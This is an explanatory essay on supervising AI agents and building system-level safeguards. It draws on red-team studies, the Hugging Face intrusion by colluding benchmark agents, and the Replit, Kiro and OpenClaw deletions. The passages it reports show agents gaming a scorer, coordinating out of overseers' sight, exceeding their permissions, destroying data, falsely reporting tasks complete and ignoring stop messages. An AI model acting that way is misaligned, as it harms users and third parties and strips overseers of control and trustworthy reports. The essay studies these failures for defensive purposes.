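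The proposal about testing is also persuasive, since separate tests of the two calendar agents would have passed both. But nobody can interrupt a large group of agents in every possible way, and the diagrams aren't ready for general use. Woods's slides mention custom examples but no tools that work at scale. They also report that AI assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as problems varied in difficulty, and that explanations didn't improve joint performance. Adding explanations to each agent's messages may therefore improve coordination less than expected.

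### Agents of Chaos

Researchers have begun to test groups of language-model agents in conditions closer to ordinary use. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small set of agents. Of the six agents named in the paper, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server.

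The agents used OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Each had its own virtual machine, file storage and email account. They could run any command on their machines, sometimes with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Every 30 minutes, a timer prompted each agent to check whether anything needed attention, though the timers often failed.

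Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands, got stuck in loops that used up resources, and accepted impostors as their owners. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program. It never properly checked that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

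Some of the failures spread from agent to agent, including unsafe practices and libellous claims about someone. The set-up could also make such failures last, because an agent that can edit its own instructions can turn another agent's bad suggestion into a standing rule that still applies after the conversation ends. A false "task complete" message is also worse in a group, because the next agent may start work relying on it.

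The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, and one success was enough for a case study. The agents also had wider permissions than a careful company would grant. But people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to be autonomous. Agents that prompt one another all day would have more opportunities to pass mistakes along. Interaction sometimes helped, too. In one of the five failed attacks that Shapira and colleagues list, agents coordinated over a suspicious request.

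### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents caused harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

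*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

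According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had concluded from published material that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Agents repeated the mistaken belief on the board, and many kept attacking Hugging Face because of it. The failure spread between agents on a very large scale, although their readiness to cheat was a separate problem.

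Impossible tasks also contributed, and the agents rarely gave up. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents also treated one another's messages as authority. One noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its assignment, and paused. Another agent, which had no power to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody had assigned any of these agents a harmful role, whereas the researchers in the Workerville experiment had set up the harmful peers deliberately.

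The main safety lesson is that testing agents one at a time reveals little about what a connected group can do. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI had planned for isolated agents, but they shared an internal service. A control structure should have shown that service as arrows between the agents, even though nobody built it for communication.

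People also missed chances to stop the agents earlier. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, security staff repaired the shared service after an outage. The repair happened to erase the board, but the leaders of the response didn't know it existed. The tests resumed, and agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI later ran its own tests and reported that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

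The outside investigation had limits as well. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they examined and could redact what they published. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", because there was so much material, so the totals are good estimates rather than exact counts.

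### When agents cross organisational boundaries

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had the records that explained the damage at Hugging Face, but it didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about its own systems on 19 July.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. With each step, the deployer has less control, and some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover.

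The same division affects who can find out what went wrong. Suppose a plant's purchasing agent orders forty drums of solvent. The supplier's agent sends a different grade, which its catalogue lists as equivalent. The carrier's agent drops the note about cold storage because its delivery form has no field for one. The plant's warehouse agent puts the drums in a warm building, and one bursts.

Each organisation's log shows only permitted actions. An investigator would need all three logs to see the sequence, as well as the text that each agent received and the version of its model. A correct grade, a surviving note or a cold building would each have prevented the loss, so no single log contains "the" cause. (How to divide the blame is a further question.)

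If one company ran all four agents, it could collect those records itself. Under federated governance, the rules could require every participant to keep them and mark each order with a shared reference number. But a supplier may not want a customer to see its prices or its agent's instructions, and it has even less reason to cooperate once it suspects its agent was at fault. In an open environment, there may be nobody to ask. An account name doesn't prove who runs an agent, and Shapira and colleagues documented impostors even in their small laboratory. Open environments can also grow quickly. Moltbook, a social platform that admits only agents, registered 2.6 million in its first weeks.

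Attribution can be hard even with complete records. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but the investigators still needed three visits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If several companies had built and deployed the agents, someone would also have to negotiate access to each company's training records.

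### Organising agents like a careful organisation

Human organisations have long had to coordinate fallible members, so their methods are a natural model for groups of agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) proposes using organisation science to design, enlarge and manage such groups. For medical diagnosis, a designer could give each agent a specialty and combine their opinions, as a hospital does. Alternatively, each agent could handle one stage of a fixed workflow. This makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce, so it is usually the better starting point for a safety engineer.

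They count an organisational principle as constructive if it improves average performance over a baseline principle:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Here S is the system of agents, H the new principle, H₀ the baseline, R the chosen measure of performance, and E the average over a set of tasks. The choice of R matters most for safety. Suppose that a new structure raises the share of tasks completed from 95% to 97% but causes a fire once in 10,000 tasks, where the old one caused none. The new structure passes if R counts only completed tasks, but fails if R also subtracts the value of more than 200 completed tasks for each fire (0.02 ÷ 0.0001). Even with such a penalty, an average could hide a loss that nobody should accept, however rare it is.

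High-reliability organisations are the obvious model for dangerous work. Researchers apply the term to groups, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air traffic controllers, that have few serious accidents given the risks they run. They treat small failures as warnings, pay close attention to current operations, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

Reporting every near miss should transfer well to agents, which have no careers to protect, provided that the reports come from the tool log and not from the agent's own account. Letting the most expert member decide is riskier. People on a carrier know who the experts are, but an agent may have only another agent's claim to expertise, and the "GO" message shows how little it can take for a message to pass as authoritative. Backup members are also less useful when they are copies of one model that fail together.

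Xian and colleagues point out that larger organisations devote more resources to monitoring, coordination and managing conflict. Six agents that can all message each other form 15 pairs, while sixty form 1,770, and any pair can pass on a bad instruction as well as a useful one. Making one of the sixty a coordinator that relays every message cuts the number of links to 59, but the coordinator's mistakes can then reach all the other agents. Xian and colleagues also acknowledge that standard theories of organisation don't account for agents' limited ability to stick to their assigned roles over a long exchange.

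A more serious objection is that good organisation makes a group better at whatever it is doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided their work, shared results and developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. A manager would want many of these habits, and they made the attack more effective.

The case for applying high-reliability principles is therefore stronger for the people who run agents than for the agents themselves. An organisation that treated small failures as warnings would have investigated the message board in May. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it doesn't rely on one agent to restrain another.

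## What can people still do once they supervise instead of operate?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires someone who can read an alert about an agent's work, judge whether the alert is real, and stop the activity. This supervisor sees much less of the work than an operator does. A plant operator who raises a reactor's temperature has just read the trend display and typed in the figure, while a supervisor sees a request to raise it or a log entry showing that the agent already has.

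A supervisor can approve actions one at a time, watch the agent and step in, or set limits beforehand on what it may do alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, puts approval of each action at level 2 of a scale from 0 to 4. At level 3, a person sets an "envelope" of permitted actions, watches the agent work inside it, and checks a sample afterwards. At level 4, people hear about the agent's actions later or not at all. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the term means level 2 or level 3.

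### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the central difficulty, which is that designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases the machine can't handle. In Ghanem's restatement, more reliable automation makes those cases rarer and more demanding, and leaves the person less practised when one occurs.

Suppose an agent runs a reactor smoothly for eleven months, then hands control to its supervisor when a valve sticks and two sensors disagree. She last set the feed by hand a year ago, so she is out of practice. She also doesn't know what the agent has been doing for the past hour, which she would know if she had been running the reactor herself.

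Research on supervised driving supports the claim about awareness much better than the claim about practice. Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, the system was on for 37 of the 41 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, about 1% of the time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, although he presumably still knew how to brake.

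Interviews suggest that his inattention wasn't peculiar to him. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reviews a study of 103 interviews with Tesla users. Many misunderstood the system's check for hands on the wheel, or easily got around it. Some knowingly broke the rules, and others used the system in unsafe conditions because they didn't know its limits.

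A second study in the same review interviewed 26 safety drivers, whose job is to supervise automated vehicles. They steered or braked before trouble developed, took over early, and shared tips about the software's weaknesses. The software failed often, which gave them good reason to stay alert. This fits research by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Ghanem, in which experts stopped checking automation that was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. A developer who cuts an agent's error rate from one in 20 to one in 2,000 may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

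There is less evidence about supervised agents, but it points the same way. Anthropic's usage data showed that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, also cited by Ghanem, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code, even though they had read the assistant's output, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. None of this evidence measures how much skill supervisors lose over the years, so that half of Bainbridge's argument still rests mainly on its plausibility.

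### Two hours of review per hour

Approval looks like the safest form of supervision because nothing happens until a person agrees. But suppose an agent takes 240 consequential actions an hour, and a proper check takes 30 seconds:

240 × 30 seconds = 7,200 seconds = 2 hours

Every hour of the agent's work takes two hours to review, so the company needs two people reviewing without breaks. One person could spend only 15 seconds on each action, or let the queue grow by 120 actions an hour. More likely, that person will start clicking "approve" without reading, which is called approval fatigue. The log will look the same as if every check had been careful.

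A company can detect when a reviewer is approving an agent's actions without checking them. Ghanem suggests comparing the rate at which the reviewer overrules the agent with the agent's measured error rate. If 1% of actions are wrong, an eight-hour shift of 1,920 actions contains about 19 bad ones, so a reviewer who approved all 1,920 almost certainly wasn't checking them.

The company could ask for approval of only one action in 20, which takes six minutes an hour. This works if somebody has correctly sorted which actions need approval, since a dangerous action that is missorted gets no review. Or a person could check one action in ten afterwards, which takes 12 minutes an hour. A fault that affects every action will show up almost immediately, but nine out of ten isolated mistakes will go unnoticed, and the person will find the tenth only after it has happened. Sampling therefore suits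 actions that somebody can undo. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, sampling within well-chosen limits catches more errors than requiring approval for every action, but the article reports no experiment that tests this.

### Working with agents that operate screens

Frequent approval also uses up the time that an agent was supposed to save. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, studied people who use agents that click and type on ordinary screens. They went through 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 that described problems with such agents, and interviewed 14 users. They sorted the failures into four stages:

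- **Input.** An agent told to create a spreadsheet made a survey instead.
- **Action.** An agent clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost the footage.
- **Output.** Asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, an agent selected the 18th and 27th.
- **Feedback.** An agent that couldn't find an item in a settings menu kept opening and closing the menu.

One user estimated that agents took five to ten times as long as doing a task the usual way. Requests for confirmation at every step added to the delay, and some people felt they might as well do the job themselves. Another user reported that an agent announced a click at coordinates (637, 20) but clicked at (1274, 40), doubling both values. A supervisor could have approved the announced click, which was correct, and the agent would still have clicked in the wrong place.

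The posts and interviews can't show how common these problems are. Agents have improved since early 2025, so the misplaced clicks are probably rarer now, but a person still needs as much time to read a request. Some users adapted by giving the agent narrower tasks or running it on a separate system, which limits the damage it can do without requiring constant attention.

### Stopping an agent in time

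A person who watches instead of approving has a different constraint. An intervention works only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + effect < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a strange payment, 40 to understand it, and 10 to decide what to do, and the stop command takes another 5 to work, for a total of 75 seconds. If the bank holds payments for two minutes, she can stop this one with 45 seconds to spare, but if the bank sends them immediately, monitoring lets her detect the loss but not prevent it.

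Wang and colleagues describe a case in which no supervisor could have met the condition. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment for the company PocketOS. It used an access token issued for managing domain names that also allowed destructive changes to live systems. In roughly nine seconds, the agent deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups.

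Designers can change both sides of the inequality. If the database provider keeps deleted data for a day, the right-hand side increases from nine seconds to 24 hours. Earlier detection helps too. In the reactor where the agent controlling the cooling masks an overfeed, a temperature alarm comes after the valve has run out of range, while an alarm on the valve comes six hours before.

### What did the person authorise?

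Even a supervisor with plenty of time can approve the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, separates three levels of authorisation. A person usually authorises a task, such as "tidy my inbox". The software's permissions cover operations, such as deleting a message. The harm appears in the outcome. A person can approve 47 operations in a row, each reasonable, without seeing the outcome they lead to. Huang applies this distinction to three incidents that people often cite as failures of oversight.

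#### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent and had tried to restrict what the agent could do. According to SFist (2025), it had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and actions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

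The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

Oversight failed first because the freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, so the agent could still run the commands. Lemkin's team also misjudged what the agent could damage because they hadn't realised that the preview and live versions used the same database. Lemkin then relied on the agent to diagnose its own failure. The Stack criticised him for believing the agent's claim about the rollback, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves the same doubt.

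Many of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He announced that Replit was separating test data from live data and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Ghanem points out that a stored snapshot limited the loss, while the instruction to stop had no effect.

#### The Amazon outage

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a problem in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

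Amazon's *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* attributes the interruption to misconfigured access controls, which it classes as user error. By this account, the "brief" interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The statement doesn't give the length of the interruption or describe what Kiro did. Amazon also denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

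The engineer had authorised a task, but also more operations than anyone intended. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Accounts differ on what other checks were required. Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed a required sign-off by two people. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that peer review wasn't mandatory until after the incident. Amazon says it added mandatory peer review for production access as a safeguard, which supports The Decoder's version.

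Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, though Gizmodo responds that no person did. Both explanations can be true, because overly broad permissions also remove the need for someone to approve the action. Nobody has reported that a person approved deleting a whole environment to solve the problem.

#### The mailbox agent

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used the agent software OpenClaw to sort her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026, she pointed it at her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

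The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's record to fit the model's context window. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails in bulk.

A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do it, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She took about a minute to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide to stop the agent, but her messages did not stop it. She had to run to the computer and end the process there. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

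The published posts explain why the agent forgot its instruction, but not why it carried on after the stop messages. A June 2026 issue of the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a bug that made the stop command useless during a long compaction. The bug may be unrelated to Yue's case, but it shows that a stop command can sometimes do nothing, so a company should test the command while the agent is busy.

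#### How well do the three levels fit?

Huang is right that nobody authorised any of these outcomes, but the argument that each operation looked plausible by itself is less convincing. Deleting a live database, deleting an environment and clearing out an inbox are each recognisably dangerous, and a check on individual operations could have caught them if it had been outside the agent's control. Approving outcomes matters more when each step is harmless by itself, as when a coding agent reads private files and later publishes its work.

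Huang also cites a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify its outcome. Yue's request would nearly meet this condition, since a program can check that no email has left the inbox. For a request like "Build me an app", which would not meet it, the person can only approve intermediate results or limit what the agent can access.

### Twelve ways that supervision fails

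Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in a much larger set of cases. They combined two public repositories of AI incidents, with 3,754 records as of June 2026, and searched for products, tags and titles that suggested an agent. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They then excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and a person, leaving 695 cases.

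Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times, ending with twelve types of failure. An incident can count under several types. The researchers also coded each incident as low autonomy, where a person takes part in each contribution the system makes, or high autonomy, where the system leads and the person delegates, approves or observes.

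| Failure | All (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| They can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| They can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| It goes beyond what they asked for | 261 | 170 | 91 |
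| **When something goes wrong** | | | |
| Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Someone notices, but has no time to act | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or take over fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| Its behaviour drifts from its role | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Its authority spreads beyond the original purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
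| People become dependent on it | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Lack of time to act appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This fits the inequality for stopping an agent, but Wang and colleagues don't treat differences between the counts as evidence of how often failures happen. Journalists reported most of these cases, and they rarely hear about errors that a supervisor caught. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so the products involved are newer as well as more autonomous. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots or voice assistants that don't pursue a goal over several steps.

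The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the 2,495 records that nobody checked would include about 205 more. All 23 fitted the existing types, which is some reassurance that the list of types is complete, but not that the counts are accurate.

The incidents are most useful for showing how approval steps fail. An agent can ignore the step, as Replit's did. The step can be missing where it is needed. At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration, and nobody had to approve the export. An agent can also inherit the permissions of the person who was supposed to be checked, and reviewers can stop reading what they approve.

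Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent, not just on the model. The three incidents fit this well. But the researchers inferred it from very different cases and didn't compare one model under two set-ups. They propose that comparison as a future test.

### When supervision works

People are still useful as supervisors, even when another model could check the agent's work. Ghanem expects a person to share fewer of a model's mistakes than a second model would, because people learn from different material and in a different way. A checking program can compare an agent's work with a written requirement, but somebody has to decide whether the requirement is right. The user of the calendar agent knows that her appointment is private even if nobody wrote that down. A person can also use another way to stop an agent when one channel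 fails, as Yue did when she reached her computer.

Ghanem lists seven conditions that review must meet to be worth counting as a safeguard, and gives a way to check each one. The plant examples here are invented.

| Condition | In the plant | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The supervisor regularly runs the reactor without the agent | Catch rate on planted faults, without help |
| Time | She has longer to decide than a proper check takes | Review time compared with time available |
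| Information | She sees the readings, their sources and the agent's uncertainty | Look for gaps in past decision records |
| Judgement first | She writes down her own view before seeing the agent's advice | Share of decisions with such a record |
| Vigilance | Planted faults turn up at unpredictable times | Catch rate over several months |
| Independence | She doesn't report to the team that runs the agent | Reporting lines |
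| Power to stop | A tested switch works before harm is irreversible | Time taken in drills |

Engineers can also use planted faults to test whether the way the agent presents its work influences the supervisor. Suppose she misses 20% of the planted faults but 50% of the agent's own errors. Ghanem would take the ratio of 50 to 20, or 2.5, as a measure of how far her mistakes coincide with the agent's. A ratio of 1 would mean that her mistakes are independent of the agent's. The planted faults have to be similar in kind and difficulty to the agent's errors, because she might otherwise miss fewer of them only because they are easier to spot.

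Most companies would struggle to meet all seven conditions for every action, and Ghanem doesn't ask them to. Approval makes sense for the few actions that are serious or hard to undo and that can wait for an informed decision. When actions are reversible and too fast to review, a person can set the limits, keep the power to stop them, and check samples.

Ghanem developed these rules for software, where a company can often restore an earlier version, and says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often can't be undone. If a command could injure someone before the supervisor can respond, the useful decision is whether to give the agent that command at all, and she or her employer makes it before the shift starts.

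## Which safeguards must move from the person into the system?

Many old safeguards worked because users were slow, few in number, easy to identify and able to understand a warning. A company that decides in advance which commands an agent may issue has to write down the limits that these traits used to provide. For instance, a shop's refund form may have no hourly limit because one clerk can only process about thirty refunds an hour. An agent could process thousands an hour through the same form without breaking a rule.

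### Rate and spending limits

Engineers can restore the missing limit by capping how many actions an agent takes in an hour, or how much it spends. Suppose an agent wrongly makes a $200 payment every two seconds and a supervisor needs 75 seconds to stop it. By then it has made 37 payments, worth $7,400. With a spending limit of $1,000 an hour, the first hour's loss can't exceed $1,000 even if the supervisor doesn't step in.

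The spending limit should cover the company's whole account, because starting another copy of an agent is easy. Fifty copies with an hourly limit of $1,000 each could together spend $50,000 an hour. Websites have a similar problem when many agents visit at once. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) proposes a queue that admits a set number of agents at a time and makes the rest wait, so that the site stays responsive for people.

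Rate limits don't help when a single action does all the damage. A limit of one deletion a day would still have let the PocketOS agent delete the live database.

### Narrow permissions

The remedy for a single destructive action is to give the agent only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege. It is central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Directorate wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

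People, like agents, often have more access than they need, but they usually know which commands they shouldn't run. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". A human administrator would probably ask why. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program misused by someone who lacks its authority.

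The agencies recommend several defences that don't depend on the agent's judgement:

- The agent has no write access to logs, and any request to delete them waits for a person's approval.
- Credentials for powerful actions are temporary and expire when the job is done.
- Software checks permission at every call, because an attacker could exploit an approval that was valid only when the agent started.
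- The agent can't change its own permissions.

### Verifiable identity

Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. The puzzles became harder as agents improved, and Lù and colleagues point out that they now keep out some people. Password prompts and two-factor authentication also fail if an agent bypasses the web page and uses the site's internal interface with a key that grants broad access. Lù and colleagues suggest that a site ask for a passkey or a biometric check when it needs to know that the user herself is present.

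Agents also need their own identities. If an agent works under its user's login, the log can't show which of them deleted a file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing requests from any key not on it.

Identity checks can't replace narrow permissions, because a verified identity shows which agent made a request but not who influenced it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then uses it to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Every request carries the agent's genuine identity, so the logs look normal.

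### Undoing and stopping

An "are you sure?" prompt works if the reader thinks about the consequences. An agent may just click "yes", so software outside the agent has to get confirmation from a person. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Their examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

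Approval fatigue limits how many requests a person can review properly, so it is better to make actions reversible where possible. A "delete" command could move files to a store that the agent has no permission to empty. Outgoing email could be held for ten minutes. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can go back to one that behaved well, but this doesn't undo what the newer version did, such as sending an email.

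An employee usually stops when told to, but Summer Yue's agent received her stop messages as more text and carried on deleting her email. In further advice on 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents among the controls a company may need. A reliable mechanism has to work without the agent's cooperation. It has to end the agent's process and also cancel its credentials, because the agent may have started other agents that are still running.

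Stopping the agent may not make an industrial plant safe. If the agent has opened the feed valve but not yet the cooling valve, halting it could leave the reactor overheating. The stop mechanism therefore has to hand over to something that can bring the equipment to a safe state. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cyber-security agency and eight partners, recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

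### Two rules for the calendar agent

General limits like these wouldn't have kept the medical appointment out of the email to colleagues, since the agent needed to read the calendar and send mail. Doshi and colleagues therefore turned the calendar agent's two requirements into rules precise enough for a program to check.

- **SPEC1**, from the requirement about private details, limits where information may flow. All details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that is private to its recipient. Users can confirm the privacy labels themselves.
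- **SPEC2**, from the requirement to notify people, fixes the order of actions. Each update to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

SPEC2 is easy to check because a program only has to look at the sequence of tool calls. It also replaces the vague word "promptly" with a definite order. However, an email with the wrong time would pass. And when two calendar agents keep moving the same meeting back and forth, SPEC2 requires all 480 emails an hour, so it needs a rate limit alongside it.

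SPEC1 is harder to enforce because the information passes through a language model. After reading the appointment's title, the model might write "for medical reasons", which reveals the secret without repeating a word of the title. To be safe, a program would have to assume that anything the model writes could be based on anything it has read.

Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy based on this assumption, which blocks all email once the agent has listed events. Combined with SPEC2, this policy leaves the agent stuck, because it has to list events to find the clash and send emails after moving the meeting, but may not send emails after listing events. A more flexible policy masks unrelated events before the model writes the email. The model then receives only Bob's meeting and its new time, so it has nothing private to leak.

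SPEC1 still allows the leak through the shared meeting's description. An engineer could prevent it by treating an update to a shared event as a message to everyone invited.

### Block, require, allow, ask

Doshi and colleagues sort the possible rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | In the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Software refuses the action | Private data can't go into an email |
| Require | A certain step must follow | Every attendee gets an email after an update |
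| Allow | The action goes ahead without a question | The first notification to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Ask | The user has to confirm | The user decides whether an email may include a private reason |

A separate program would check each tool call against the rules before the call runs, and would block any call that breaks a rule, even if the model ignored that rule. The main difference from Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit is that the freeze was only text in the agent's instructions.

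How well the tiers work depends on what goes in each. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one option, asking for confirmation when an email goes outside the company but not when it stays inside. That rule would have missed the leak in their own example, because the email about the appointment went to colleagues. Sorting emails by content rather than destination would work better here.

### Labels on tools and data

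To apply such rules, the program has to know which data are private and what each tool can do. The Model Context Protocol has only a few optional annotations for this and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would make three kinds of label compulsory:

- what a tool can do, such as read, write or execute;
- whether a piece of data is confidential;
- whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted.

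The program could block any flow of data marked "private" into a tool marked "external write". Data can also be marked "unsure", for example when a title might contain personal information, and the program would then ask the user.

The rule fails if a label is wrong. If the calendar service marks a private appointment "public", the program will let it through every time. A company can probably trust labels on tools it built itself. For other tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest buying only from trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels first.

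A second language model that screens outgoing email would need no labels, but it can only make a leak less likely. If it misses 1% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a rule that blocks every labelled flow, repeated attempts don't raise the chance of a leak, which is the main argument for the extra work of labelling.

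### The Alloy check

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic so that software can search it for errors. They described the agent's steps, its tools, and the messages between them, each with labels. They defined a leak as any case where private data reaches a tool that shouldn't receive it. They also described the protective steps, such as confirmation by the user.

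Alloy then searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed size. It quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. It also found safe sequences that the rules still allowed, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without private details. This second result matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

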